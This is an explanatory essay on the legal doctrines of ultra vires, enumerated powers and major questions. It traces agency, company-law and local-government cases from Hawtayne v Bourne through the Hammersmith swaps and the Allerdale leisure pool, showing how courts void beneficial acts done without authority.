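# Ultra vires, enumerated powers and the major-questions doctrine: why law voids good acts done without authority

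## What does it mean to act beyond one's powers?

*Ultra vires* is Latin for "beyond the powers". Lawyers use the phrase when someone who has only the powers given by somebody else goes beyond them. A company has the powers in its charter, a city council has those a legislature gave it, and the US federal government has those listed in the Constitution. If such a body acts outside its powers and someone challenges the act, courts will usually refuse it legal effect, even if the act was sensible, well meant or useful. Ultra vires in this sense belongs to company law and public law, and two related doctrines set similar limits elsewhere. Under the doctrine of enumerated powers, a government with a closed list of powers in a constitution or treaty has only the powers that the list states or implies. Under the major-questions doctrine, the US Supreme Court requires the executive to show clear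 authorization from Congress for powers of extraordinary economic or political significance.

All three doctrines share their basic ideas with the law of agency, the branch of private law on acting for others. An English mining case from 1841 shows those ideas in a simple form.

### The mine manager's loan

In *Hawtayne v Bourne* the owners of a mine owed their labourers wages, and the labourers levied distress warrants (orders for seizing a debtor's goods) on the mine's materials. The managing agent borrowed money from a bank on the owners' credit to pay the labourers. The bank then sued one of the owners for repayment.

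The Court of Exchequer held that the agent had no power to bind the owners to the loan. Baron Parke, one of the judges, said the agent's authority was to carry on the mine's affairs "in the usual manner". Nobody had expressly told him that he could borrow, and the bank had not proved that mines of this sort ordinarily ran on bank loans. The judges did not think that an emergency, here the threat to the mine's materials, could give him a power that the owners had not. In *Skillman v. Lachman*, an 1863 decision of the Supreme Court of California, Crocker summed up their ruling: no rule of law lets such an agent raise money and pledge the owners' credit, even in a sudden emergency.

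The loan may well have been a good idea. It paid men who had earned their wages, and it met a debt that the owners owed anyway. But the court decided the case on legality, which concerns whether the person who arranged the loan had the authority to do so, rather than on merit, which concerns whether the loan was a good idea. English public law has separate procedures for these questions. A body hearing a full appeal can replace a poor decision with a better one, while a court on judicial review considers only whether the decision-maker had the power and used it lawfully.

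Two railway cases show the separation more clearly. In *Cox v Midland Counties Railway* (1849), the court held that a station master had no authority to engage medical help for an injured passenger at the company's expense. In *Walker v Great Western Railway* (1867), the general manager did have authority to order medical attendance for an injured employee on the company's credit. Both patients needed treatment, but the men who sent for it held different offices.

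Crocker argued for protecting owners in this way because shares in a Californian mine such as the Gold Hill Company changed hands freely, so an owner could find himself in business with strangers, and debts made by others could "sweep away all his property". The company's foreman had signed a promissory note for $102 of lumber, at three per cent interest a month. Crocker wrote that the foreman might have had power to buy the lumber, but that this was "very different" from power to sign a note on those terms. Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, stated the general principle in 1886, in a sentence that *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* quotes: "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

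This reasoning is strongest where the act exposes the owners to a new burden, and the loan in *Hawtayne* only partly did that, since the owners already owed the wages. Later courts made some allowance for this. Under a 1934 ruling on SierraLII, an online library of Sierra Leone's law, a lender can recover whatever part of an unauthorized loan went to pay the principal's existing legal debts. The lender recovers it in equity, the body of rules that courts developed to soften the common law. The agent still had no power to borrow, but the principal is no worse off, because he pays the lender what he would otherwise have paid his old creditor.

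One judge in a Scottish case of 1871 about a jointly run farm (on BAILII) went further and favoured giving a managing partner a discretionary power to borrow, because quick money may be the only thing that keeps a venture from "breaking down altogether". But a managing partner, unlike some hired managers, has his own stake in the business. Aitken, in *Negotiorum Gestio and the Common Law* (1988), contrasts the English position with the civil-law tradition descended from Rome, in which a person who manages another's affairs unasked can often recover the expense. The common law has a few exceptions for necessity, such as the one for a ship's master far from home. Aitken traces them to the old Admiralty and church courts, whose judges had trained in Roman law.

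### The parts of a delegation

A grant is the document or instruction that gives powers. In *Hawtayne* it was the agent's appointment, and elsewhere it may be a statute, a charter, a constitution or a treaty. The owners in *Hawtayne* were the grantors, who had made the grant and could change it. The delegate is whoever acts under the grant, whether a person, a public body or an AI system. Agency law calls the grantor the "principal" and the delegate the "agent". The agent's loan was beneficial overreach, an act outside the grant that does good or is sincerely meant to.

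A grant can confer a power expressly or by implication, when courts treat an unstated power as included because the stated powers need it. Implied powers are unavoidable because no grantor could list every small step that a job involves, and most disputes are about how far they go. English courts decided this trade by trade. A horse dealer's agent had implied authority to warrant that a horse he sold was sound, since dealers' agents commonly gave warranties. In *Brady v Todd* (1861), the court held that a private owner's servant had no such authority when he sold a horse privately. A servant whom the owner sent to sell the horse at a public fair did have that authority.

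Courts therefore give much more weight to what is usual in the business than to what would be useful on the day. In *Dickinson v Valpy* (1829), the directors of a mining company had accepted a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money that binds whoever accepts it. To make a shareholder pay, the holder of the bill needed evidence that a business of that kind could not carry out its purposes without such bills, or that similar companies usually drew them. "Necessary" in these cases refers to the needs of the type of business, although the bank in *Hawtayne* wanted it to cover the needs of one bad week.

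Actual authority is the authority that the grantor has given, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority is the authority that an outsider may reasonably believe the agent has, based on the grantor's own words or conduct. In *Hawken v Bourne*, another mining case of 1841, the company's prospectus and share certificates promised that the mine would buy all its supplies for cash and run up no debts. The resident agent still ordered supplies on credit, as agents at such mines customarily did. The court made a shareholder pay, because a private limit on the agent's authority did not bind a supplier who had not known of it.

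legalguide.ie's *Types of Agency*, an Irish guide, sets out the conditions. The principal, or someone acting with the principal's authority, must have led the outsider to believe in the agent's authority, and the outsider must have relied on that belief. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The protection also runs one way: the outsider can enforce the deal, while the principal cannot unless he first ratifies it, that is, approves it after the fact. The US Supreme Court had explained the policy in a case of 1830. A principal is ordinarily bound only as far as he authorized the agent, but for the sake of "public security" courts often apply the rule "that he who trusts must pay".

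The bank in *Hawtayne* could not rely on apparent authority, because managing a mine did not normally involve borrowing from banks and the owners had done nothing to suggest otherwise. Courts in the American West also placed this risk on the bank. In *Bank of Commerce v. Baird Mining Company* (1906), a New Mexico case, a bank had given cash for a bill that a mine's managing agent drew in the company's name. The court held that a bank that does so without inquiring into the agent's authority acts "at his peril".

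Apparent authority determines who bears the loss between two people who both dealt with the agent, but it doesn't give the agent permission to act. The agent who bought on credit in *Hawken* had still exceeded his instructions, and the owners could still have held him responsible for that.

### Forbidden, unauthorized, and merely unwise

That agent had done something forbidden: the company's own papers ruled out debt. The agent in *Hawtayne* had broken no such instruction. Nobody had told him not to borrow; nobody had told him that he could, either. For an ordinary person spending his own money, the absence of a prohibition is enough, since private individuals may do whatever the law does not forbid. A delegate is in the reverse position. He needs to point to something in the grant that covers the act, and if he finds nothing, the result for his power to bind the owners is much the same as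 if they had said no. (It may matter a good deal for blame. Defying an instruction is worse than misjudging a silence.)

A person who uses an authorized power badly still acts within it. If a mine manager who may buy pumps buys a poor one at a high price, the owners must pay for it. They can dismiss him, and perhaps sue him for carelessness, but they cannot refuse to pay the seller because the purchase was foolish. The loan in *Hawtayne*, by contrast, was outside the borrower's power even though it was arguably a good decision.

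A grant may limit the purpose of a power as well as its subject. In *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd* (1929), a man held a power of attorney, a formal document authorizing him to act for another person (the principal), and used cheques on the principal's bank account to pay his own debts. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought the power allowed this, given a letter the principal had written to his bankers. The House of Lords disagreed. It adopted the view of Russell, the dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal, that such a power exists for managing the principal's affairs, and that an attorney cannot "make presents to himself" without clear words allowing it. The attorney could therefore draw cheques on the account, but not to pay his own debts.

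### How courts read a broad grant

Grantors often use sweeping language, and a delegate may reasonably wonder why authority over "all business" does not cover every transaction. The leading case on this question is *Attwood v Munnings* (1827). Munnings, a merchant, went abroad and left powers of attorney so that others, including his wife, could run his affairs. The powers covered accepting bills that his agents or correspondents drew on him, and also contained general words. Burleigh, a business associate, drew a bill on Munnings to raise money for a venture the two men shared, and Munnings's wife accepted it in her husband's name. The holder of the bill sued Munnings.

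The holder of the bill lost. The judges read the document as covering only Munnings's own separate business, not the affairs of a joint venture, and they did not accept that Burleigh had drawn the bill as an agent. They also held that general words in such a document give the attorney whatever further powers he needs for its particular purposes, but do not add new purposes. The court had little sympathy for the holder, because the signature showed that someone was signing on another's behalf and a prudent person would have asked to see the authority.

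An earlier decision, *Hogg v Snaith* (1808), is perhaps an even plainer illustration. A power of attorney let the agent collect money due to the principal, bring actions to recover it, "and to do all other business". The court took the last phrase to mean all other business connected with recovering the money, so the agent could not sign over a bill of exchange received in the course of doing so. The rule for borrowing was stricter still. In 1893 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for the British colonies, decided *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant Ltd v La Banque Du Peuple*, and the ICLR headnote states that a "power to borrow must be express".

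Courts read informal instructions more generously. If the instructions were ambiguous, an agent who acted in good faith on one fair reading was within his authority, even when the principal had meant another. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar and allowed the agent 50 tons more or less if that helped him find a suitable ship. The agent shipped 400 tons, and the House of Lords held that he had carried out the order. This rule gives principals a reason to write clearly, because they bear the risk of their own ambiguity.

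The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, is the modern American statement of these rules. It says that an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to act that way, and the belief accords with what the principal has communicated to the agent by words or conduct. This authority covers acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. The agent also has a duty to "take action only within the scope of the agent's actual authority" and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who breaches this duty is liable for any loss the breach causes.

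The test is somewhat more favorable to a manager like the one in *Hawtayne* than the old cases were, because it starts from the principal's objectives, and keeping the mine's equipment was surely one of them. He would still need to show that he reasonably believed, based on something the owners had said or done, that they wanted *him* to borrow for it. A belief that the loan would benefit them would not be enough. Since the test applies at the moment of acting, a good result afterwards cannot create authority he lacked when he signed.

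### Void and voidable acts

A void act has no legal effect from the start, while a voidable act is valid until someone entitled to set it aside does so. The difference matters when third parties are involved. Suppose a swindler buys a painting by fraud and resells it to an innocent buyer. If the first sale was voidable and the owner had not yet cancelled it, the innocent buyer generally keeps the painting. If the first sale was void, the swindler never owned the painting and could not pass ownership on. Even a void act can have practical force, since people tend to obey an official order until a court declares it invalid.

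An agent's unauthorized contract is not quite void or voidable. It does not bind the principal, but he may ratify it, and then it takes effect much as if he had authorized it from the start. He can do this only if he had the power to make the contract himself. Nineteenth-century courts reasoned that a corporation could not authorize an agent to do what it had no power to do itself, so they treated contracts beyond the corporation's powers as wholly void.

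The three doctrines differ in who makes the grant and in what a court does about a breach:

| Doctrine | Who grants the powers | Who polices the limit | What happens to an act outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra vires, companies | The legislature and the shareholders, through a statute or charter | Courts, when a shareholder or a party to the deal objects | Traditionally void; modern statutes protect most outsiders |
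| Ultra vires, public bodies | The legislature, through a statute | Courts, on judicial review | The court quashes it or declares it unlawful |
| Enumerated powers | A people through a constitution, or states through a treaty | Constitutional or treaty courts | The court holds the law invalid or annuls it |
| Major questions | Congress, through a statute | US federal courts | The court blocks or sets aside the executive's action |

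The major-questions doctrine differs from the others in the table because it is a rule for interpreting the grant of power itself. The others start with a limit and are used to test whether an act exceeds it. The doctrine's closest parallel in agency law is the old rule that a power to borrow must be express.

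## Why did courts void contracts that companies wanted, and why did legislatures stop them?

A principal can usually ratify an agent's unauthorized deal. But in 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that nobody could ratify a contract outside a company's powers, even by a unanimous shareholder vote. English law kept this rule for about a century, and so did many of the countries that had borrowed their company law from England.

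### A railway from Antwerp to Tournai

*Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* concerned a company registered under the Companies Act 1862, which required every company to file a memorandum of association, a public document listing its "objects", the businesses it existed to carry on. Ashbury's objects clause covered making, selling and hiring out railway carriages and other equipment, acting as "mechanical engineers and general contractors", and trading in things like mines, timber and coal. It did not list building railway lines, but the directors bought a concession for a line between Antwerp and Tournai in Belgium and agreed to finance its construction by a contractor named Riche and his brother. The company later repudiated the agreement. When Riche sued, the company pleaded that it had never had the power to agree.

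Riche relied first on the words "general contractors". Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, read them together with the words just before them, so that they covered only the sort of contracting that mechanical engineers do. On Riche's reading, he pointed out, the company could have gone into marine insurance. (The judges in *Attwood v Munnings* had treated the general words in a power of attorney in much the same way.)

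Riche also argued that the shareholders had approved the contract. Six judges in the court below had split evenly on this argument, which left an earlier judgment for Riche standing. Mr Justice Blackburn, one of the three who sided with Riche, thought a corporation could make any contract unless the legislature had taken that power away. In his view, an objects clause stopped the directors and the majority from committing an unwilling minority. If he was right, the consent of every shareholder would have cured the defect.

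The Lords disagreed with him. The company owed its existence to the 1862 Act, which required it to state its objects and then barred it from changing them. The memorandum therefore fixed "the ambit and extent of vitality and power" that the law had given the company (quoted in Goldenberg, 1975, *The Doctrine of Ultra Vires*). Lord Cairns reasoned that even if every shareholder had sat in one room and voted for the Belgian contract, they would only have been attempting together what Parliament had forbidden. Ashbury did have an internal rule for extending its business by special resolution, but shareholders could not use it to give the company a power that the Act withheld. The contract was void from the start, so the shareholders could not ratify it.

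Lord Cairns gave two reasons for reading the Act so strictly. Investors in a carriage works should know that their money would stay in that business, and lenders should know that the company's funds would not be spent on another trade.

The first reason is not enough to support the whole decision. Shareholders who all consent to a new venture don't need protection from it, although people who buy shares later might. Goldenberg shows that the doctrine did little for creditors either. Courts refused to let an ordinary creditor intervene when a company spent money outside its objects. In *Page v. Austen*, a Canadian decision of 1884, Mr Justice Strong held that a company's property was no more a trust fund for its general creditors than an individual debtor's property would be. The doctrine helped creditors only if the company later failed. Anyone who had supplied the unauthorized business could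 not claim on the contract, so more was left for the other creditors, even though the excluded suppliers had often done nothing wrong.

### How lawyers wrote the limit away

Five years after *Ashbury*, the Lords softened the rule in *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), which concerned an agreement by one railway company to supply rolling stock to another. Lord Selborne, who had also sat in *Ashbury*, said that judges should apply the doctrine reasonably and treat whatever was fairly incidental to a company's authorized objects as within its powers, unless the grant expressly prohibited it. Companies therefore had implied powers, much as agents did. A carriage maker could rent an office and hire clerks even if its memorandum mentioned neither.

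Company lawyers did not want to depend on a judge's idea of what was incidental. *Objects and Powers in Company Law*, an article in the Sydney Law Review, describes how they wrote out every ancillary power a company might need, then added other businesses it might later want to enter. Judges responded by picking out a "main" object and treating the rest as serving it. In *Re German Date Coffee* (1882), the promoters had formed a company to work a German patent for making coffee from dates. The company never got the German patent, but it was making date coffee under a Swedish one, and most of its shareholders wanted to carry on. The court ordered it to close because its main object had failed.

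Lawyers then added a closing paragraph declaring that every item in the list was an independent object. The House of Lords accepted this device in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). A rubber company had an objects clause of some thirty paragraphs, and its liquidator argued that it had no power to take shares in an oil company. The judges disliked the drafting, and one complained that such documents buried a company's real business under a mass of words, but they enforced it. Lord Parker's reason, which *From Ultra Vires to Agency* (1986) quotes, was that an outsider may assume that a company can do whatever its memorandum expressly authorizes.

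Judges still enforced one limit after that. Introductions Ltd, a company founded to look after foreign visitors to Britain, turned to breeding pigs and borrowed from a bank that knew about the new business. Its memorandum contained a power to borrow and a paragraph making every power an independent object. Lord Justice Harman said that "you cannot convert a power into an object merely by saying so", and the Court of Appeal held the loan ultra vires because borrowing only makes sense for some further purpose, and pig breeding was not an authorized one.

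But lawyers had already found a simpler form of words. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), a housing developer's memorandum let it carry on any business that its directors thought it could usefully combine with its existing ones. The developer had introduced another firm to a source of finance, and the firm refused to pay the £20,000 fee, arguing that finding finance was outside the developer's objects. The Court of Appeal upheld the clause. From then on, a company whose founders had taken competent advice could pursue any business its directors honestly believed useful, so the directors were in effect setting the limits of their own authority. The protection Lord Cairns had promised investors survived mainly in companies with old or carelessly drafted documents.

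### Giving away the shareholders' money

Gifts show most directly how the doctrine treats good acts done without authority, because in most of these cases everyone agreed the money would do good.

In *Hutton v West Cork Railway* (1883), a railway company had sold its line and was about to dissolve. A general meeting voted £1,050 to staff who were losing their jobs and £1,500 to directors who had never drawn a salary. Neither group had any legal claim to the money, and the Court of Appeal stopped both payments. Lord Justice Bowen, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that a railway could treat its porters to tea in the country, because such kindness helps the business to run. But he held that a company could have only such "cakes and ale" as were "required for the benefit of the company". Good faith was not enough, he said, because a lunatic might give away a company's money in perfect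 good faith. The West Cork company had no future business that grateful staff could help with, so the payments were purely charity.

Brunner Mond, a chemical manufacturer, was still in business when it voted to give £100,000 to universities and scientific institutions that its directors would choose. A shareholder objected that the benefit would go to the world at large, but the court allowed the gift in *Evans v Brunner Mond* (1921). The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *A.P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow* (1953) later summarized the evidence that the company was always looking for trained scientists and wanted to encourage more people to become scientists. The judge in *Evans* did not find this benefit to the company too remote.

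The size of a gift did not decide whether it was valid. Mr Justice Eve, who had allowed the £100,000 gift, refused in *Re Lee, Behrens* (1932) to uphold a pension of £500 a year for the widow of a former managing director. He asked whether the transaction was reasonably incidental to the company's business, whether it was genuine, and whether it was made for the company's own benefit and prosperity. A pension granted some years after the man's death did not obviously help the company's business.

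The best-known American case involved a much smaller sum. In July 1951 the directors of A.P. Smith, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants with about 300 employees, voted to give $1,500 to Princeton University. According to Time magazine, some stockholders objected that a company may spend its funds only on furthering its business. The company asked a court for a ruling. Its president testified that the gift was a sound investment in goodwill and in a supply of trained staff, and a former chairman of United States Steel testified that capitalism owed its survival to a considerable degree to independent universities.

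The objectors accepted that Princeton needed the money and that private universities served the public well. They argued only that the company's certificate of incorporation gave it no power to make the gift, and that New Jersey's statutes allowing corporate donations could not apply to a company formed in 1896, decades before the legislature passed them.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the gift. Mr Justice Jacobs thought that companies now held much of the wealth from which individuals used to give, and that a power to support universities within reasonable limits was now incidental to their proper objects. He added that the gift would pass even the old test, because it bore on the "actual survival of the corporation in a free enterprise system". On the statutes, he relied on New Jersey's right, reserved since 1846, to alter company charters. The legislature had used that right with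 some caution in its 1950 Act, which let a company give reasonable sums to educational and charitable bodies but required its stockholders' approval for anything above one per cent of its capital and surplus. There was also no sign that the directors had used the money for a pet cause.

The survival argument would justify almost any gift to a worthy institution. A hydrant maker does benefit from a free society, but it gets that benefit whether or not it sends Princeton $1,500. Under the common-law rule, judges could count only the good a gift did the company, not the good it did its recipients, so sympathetic judges found inventive ways to identify a benefit to the company. The statute is a stronger ground for the decision. By 1953, 29 states had passed laws on corporate giving, and in those states a director who wanted to be generous could point to a grant of power with a stated limit.

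England reached a similar position by a different route. In *Re Horsley & Weight* (1982), the Court of Appeal upheld a pension policy that a company had bought for one of its directors, because the company's memorandum listed pensions and charitable gifts among its objects. Lord Justice Buckley saw no reason why a company's objects had to be commercial, and said its founders could choose philanthropic ones. Parliament reversed the result in *Hutton* for employees. Under what is now section 247 of the Companies Act 2006, a company that is closing or selling its business may provide for its staff even if the company gains nothing from it, subject to rules on who must approve the payment.

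### The coke supplier

In the gift cases, the dispute was between a company and its own investors. The ultra vires doctrine did more damage when the dispute was with an outsider who had delivered something and wanted to be paid.

Jon Beauforte (London) Ltd had a memorandum that authorized it to make gowns. It went into the business of making veneered panels instead, built a factory, and failed. One of its creditors was a firm that had supplied it with coke, a fuel. Nobody at the firm had read the company's memorandum or knew that it didn't cover panels. A gown maker could also have wanted coke, to heat its workrooms, but the company had ordered it on notepaper that described it as a maker of veneered panels, so the firm knew what business the coke was for. The firm also had "constructive notice" of the memorandum, which means that the law treated it as knowing the contents of any document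 on the public register. In *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953) the court therefore treated the firm as knowing that it was supplying an unauthorized business, and rejected its claim.

Ignorance of the limit had protected the supplier in *Hawken v Bourne*, but it did not protect the coke supplier, because this limit was in a public file. Hardly any coke supplier would think of consulting that file, and Goldenberg points out that even one who did would have to judge at its own risk whether a deal fell within the company's objects.

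Companies could also use the doctrine to get out of bargains they regretted. In *Machray's Department Store v. Zionist Labor Organization*, a 1966 Manitoba case, a society that had agreed to buy land escaped the purchase because it had no capacity to own any. Ashbury had done much the same to Riche. Courts did block the most blatant attempts. Goldenberg describes Canadian and Australian decisions in which a borrower who had spent the money could not avoid repaying it by arguing that the lender had no power to lend. Still, the rule harmed many of the people it was meant to protect when they dealt with companies. In Britain an official committee recommended abandoning it as early as 1945, saying that it gave shareholders only an illusion of protection and was a pitfall for everybody else.

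### Moving the penalty inside the company

The change in Britain came from Europe. The European Economic Community's First Company Law Directive of 1968 required member states to treat a company as bound by the acts of its governing organs, even those outside its objects. States could make an exception where the company proved that the other party knew the act was outside its objects or could not have been unaware of it. Publication of the company's documents was not enough to prove this, which ended constructive notice, at least on this point. Britain passed a first, rather grudging version of the rule in 1972, just before it joined the Community.

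The present British rules are in the Companies Act 2006. Under section 31, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles, the internal rules that the shareholders adopt, specifically restrict them. Under section 39, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution denied it the capacity to act. Under section 40, if an outsider deals with the company in good faith, the law treats the directors' power to bind it as free of any limit in its constitution. The outsider has no duty to look for limits, and even knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not by itself bad faith. Section 40 protects outsiders more than the doctrine of apparent authority in agency law does.

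None of this permits directors to exceed their powers. Section 171 requires them to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. A director who breaks that duty may have to compensate the company for its loss. A shareholder can ask a court to forbid an unauthorized deal, but only before the company is legally obliged to go through with it. If the other party is a director or someone connected with one, the company can generally have the deal set aside.

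Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, made a similar change in section 124 of its General Corporation Law. A corporation's lack of power no longer invalidates its acts, but a stockholder can still raise it to stop an act, the corporation can raise it when suing the directors or officers responsible, and the state's Attorney General can raise it too. If a stockholder sues over a contract that the corporation has not yet performed, and every party to the contract is before the court, the judge may set it aside where that would be fair and order compensation for the resulting losses. The compensation cannot include the profit a party had hoped to make.

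Under the modern British rules Riche would almost certainly have won. Ashbury would have had to honour the Belgian contract or pay damages for breaking it, and its shareholders could then have pursued the directors who signed it. Legislatures kept the limits on companies' powers but made the person who exceeded them liable instead of voiding the contract. This is fairly close to what Mr Justice Blackburn had thought the law already was.

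English judges were moving the same way without waiting for Parliament. In the *Rolled Steel* case of the mid-1980s, a steel company had guaranteed the debts of another firm that its controlling director owned, and the creditor knew that the guarantee served none of the steel company's purposes. The Court of Appeal held that giving guarantees was within the company's capacity, whatever the purpose. But the directors had abused that power, and the creditor could not enforce the guarantee because it knew of the abuse, whereas an innocent creditor could have. *From Ultra Vires to Agency* criticizes this reasoning for confusingly mixing agency law into a doctrine about capacity. The criticism is reasonable as legal theory, but the decision did place the loss on a party that had known of the abuse.

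Under the newer rule, the company must perform the unauthorized contract, and if the directors cannot afford to repay what it loses, the shareholders bear the loss. Legislatures evidently thought this fairer than leaving the loss with outsiders such as the coke supplier, since shareholders choose the directors and can remove them. They did not extend the rule to every kind of body, so a local council's contract could still be void for lack of power long after a company's could not.

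Charities are another partial exception. Many British charities are companies, and section 42 of the 2006 Act withholds the protection of sections 39 and 40 from some of the people who deal with them. An outsider is protected if he did not know that the company was a charity. If he did know, he must have paid full value and been unaware that the act was outside the charity's constitution or its directors' powers. So someone who accepts a gift from a company he knows is a charity may have to return it if the charity had no power to make it. In England and Wales, the members of a charitable company also need the consent of the regulator, the Charity Commission, to change its objects. Unlike the members of an ordinary company, who vote about their own investment, they are voting about money that other people gave for a particular purpose, and most of those donors have no vote.

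## What happens when a public body does good that it has no power to do?

Like a charity, a local council spends other people's money for purposes set by somebody else, but most of those people have no choice about paying. In the House of Lords' *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), Lord Templeman said that an English council's money came from national taxpayers, local taxes on residents, and income such as rents. He described a council as "not a sovereign body". Although elected, it can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorized.

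Legislatures could release companies from the ultra vires doctrine because investors choose where to put their money, elect the directors, and can usually sell their shares if they dislike the results. Local taxpayers have no shares to sell, and in the 1980s businesses paid a large part of the local property tax, known as rates, without having a vote in council elections. So while Parliament was protecting people who dealt with companies, English courts went on striking down council schemes, including some popular ones.

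### Fulham's laundry and London's fares

Fulham's council ran a wash-house, where people came to wash their clothes, under an Act of 1846. It then began selling customers a bag to fill with dirty clothes and leave for council staff to wash, which suited anyone who could not spare the time to do it themselves. In *Attorney-General v Fulham Corporation* (1921), the court held that the Act let councils provide somewhere for people to do their own washing, but did not let them do it for people, and ordered the council to keep within its powers. The distinction mattered because the new service was in effect a laundry backed by local taxpayers, and Parliament had never decided that councils should run one.

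The Greater London Council (GLC) tried a much larger scheme. In 1981 Labour won control of it after promising to cut bus and Underground fares, and the new council cut them by a quarter, partly to get people out of their cars. It paid for the cut with an extra rate of 6.1p in the pound. Bromley, an outer borough without an Underground station, challenged the scheme in court. The GLC relied on the Transport (London) Act 1969, which allowed it to make grants to London Transport for any purpose.

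Bromley won in the Court of Appeal. Commercial Motor, a trade magazine, reported that Lord Denning thought the GLC had been generous to travellers and "less than fair to the ratepayers". That December, the House of Lords unanimously upheld the decision. According to Commercial Motor's *Lord's GLC ruling* (1981), the GLC expected to lose at least a tenth of its routes as a result. Fares roughly doubled the following March.

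*Bromley v Greater London Council* is only partly an example of a missing power. Some of the Lords read the 1969 Act narrowly. It required the GLC to promote "economic" transport, which they took to mean that London Transport should try to cover its costs, with grants for losses it could not avoid. Lord Diplock was more concerned with how the GLC had used its power. The extra rate would raise about £119 million, but only £69 million would help passengers. The other £50 million would replace a national grant that the GLC lost by overspending, so ratepayers were paying far more than passengers gained. The Lords also objected that the council's majority had treated its election promise as binding instead of reconsidering the cost.

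Later events support the view that the GLC had misused a power it did have. It proposed a cheaper, better-researched plan, and in 1983 the High Court allowed it. Commercial Motor's *GLC can cut fares* reported the court's view that the GLC had the power to subsidize London Transport in support of such a plan.

Who pays can depend on whether a public body misused a power or lacked it. Two councils in Cornwall had leased houses without checking the market rent. Their successor, Cornwall Council, later argued that this carelessness with public money made the leases void, and a High Court judge agreed. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him in 2012, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Council cannot escape leases on grounds of own breaches of fiduciary duty*. The old councils had the power to take leases, and Cornwall could not rely on their bad bargaining to avoid paying the landlord.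 The Court of Appeal had reached a similar position for companies in *Rolled Steel*.

The *Bromley* ruling also led the GLC to announce that it could no longer pay for cheap travel for pensioners and disabled people, which it had funded since 1974. A minister told the House of Lords that the case had nothing to do with those concessions (Hansard, 1982), but the GLC's lawyers had looked for a specific power to pay for them and found none. Other councils had been given that power in 1968 and 1969, whereas the GLC had taken over its scheme from the London boroughs. A generous and uncontroversial scheme had therefore run on doubtful authority for about eight years. The government brought in a short bill to give the GLC the same power as other councils, and the problem was fixed in a few months.

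### Hammersmith's swaps

The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham owed £390 million in March 1989, most of it for building projects, and nobody doubted that these loans were lawful. The council had also entered into hundreds of interest-rate swaps since December 1983, most of them between April 1987 and February 1989. In a swap, two parties agree on a notional sum, which neither lends, and each pays the other interest on it at a different rate. Suppose a council receives a fixed 10 per cent on a notional £10 million and pays the market rate. It makes £200,000 a year if the market rate falls to 8 per cent and loses £400,000 if the rate rises to 14 per cent.

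Hammersmith hoped to use its winnings to help pay the interest on its debt. But the notional sums in its swaps came to about £6 billion, some fifteen times what it owed, so most of the swaps must have been bets on interest rates rather than protection against changes in the cost of its own loans. British rates then nearly doubled between mid-1988 and mid-1989, and the council faced enormous losses. The district auditor, who checked its accounts, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful, and the council supported him.

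The banks relied on section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council do anything "conducive or incidental to the discharge of any of their functions". The section enacted much the same rule about incidental powers that Lord Selborne had applied to railway companies in 1880. The banks conceded that the swaps made between April 1987 and July 1988 were unlawful but defended some of the later ones, and the Court of Appeal thought some of these might have been incidental to the council's borrowing.

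The House of Lords held that all the swaps were beyond the council's powers. Schedule 13 of the 1972 Act already set out in detail how councils could borrow, and the Lords found this inconsistent with any incidental power to make swaps, as Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC* explains. Lord Templeman added that an activity is not incidental to a council's functions merely because it is convenient or profitable. The ruling therefore also voided the swaps of cautious councils, even a single swap that reduced a council's risk by fixing the cost of one loan.

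The banks bore most of the loss. Everyone had thought councils were very safe customers. Lord Goff later wrote that many banks had dealt with them honestly and had never imagined that "a rule as technical as the ultra vires doctrine" could undo the deals. A bank that had guessed interest rates correctly could not collect what the council owed under the swap, but it might still owe money on a matching swap it had made with someone else to limit its risk.

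The courts then dealt with money that had already changed hands through restitution, the branch of law that makes people give back gains they have no right to keep. One of the test cases was *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). In June 1987 a German bank had paid Islington's council £2.5 million up front in return for making lower payments later under the swap, so in practice the council was borrowing. Lord Goff noted that this appealed to councils whose rates (local property taxes) the government had capped, because the usual controls on borrowing did not apply. Islington made four payments to the bank, totalling £1,354,474.07, before it stopped.

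Since the contract was void, each side had to return what it had received, and the judge ordered Islington to pay the difference:

£2,500,000.00 − £1,354,474.07 = £1,145,525.93

The council accepted this by the time the case reached the House of Lords, and contested only the interest. The lower courts had awarded compound interest, reasoning that the council had held the bank's money on trust. A majority of the Lords disagreed that there was a trust and allowed only simple interest. Lord Goff dissented on the interest, and thought that unwinding a case purely about money should be simple. *Simple Interest Only?*, an article on the decision, blamed the result on the old division between the common law and equity.

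So the bank got its money back but lost the profit it would have made from a valid contract. It fared much better than the coke supplier in *Re Jon Beauforte*. But restitution is available only against someone who has received something, so it didn't help a Swiss bank that had relied on a council's guarantee.

### A leisure pool in Cumbria

Allerdale's council wanted a leisure pool for its residents, but national controls limited its spending and borrowing. The council set up a company to build a pool and timeshare apartments, and planned to pay for the pool from the timeshare profits. The company borrowed £6 million from Credit Suisse, and the council guaranteed the loan. The apartments sold badly, the company went into liquidation, and the bank claimed £5,233,312.85 from the council.

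The bank pointed to section 111 again and to a 1976 Act that let councils provide recreational facilities, including "assistance of any kind". Magrath (1996), in *Council scheme was unlawful*, gives Lord Justice Neill's reasons for rejecting both. He read "assistance" as help for people using the facilities, not for companies building them. He also reasoned that Parliament had already provided a way to pay for a pool, by letting the council borrow the money itself within statutory limits, and that an implied power under section 111 could not be an "escape route" from those limits.

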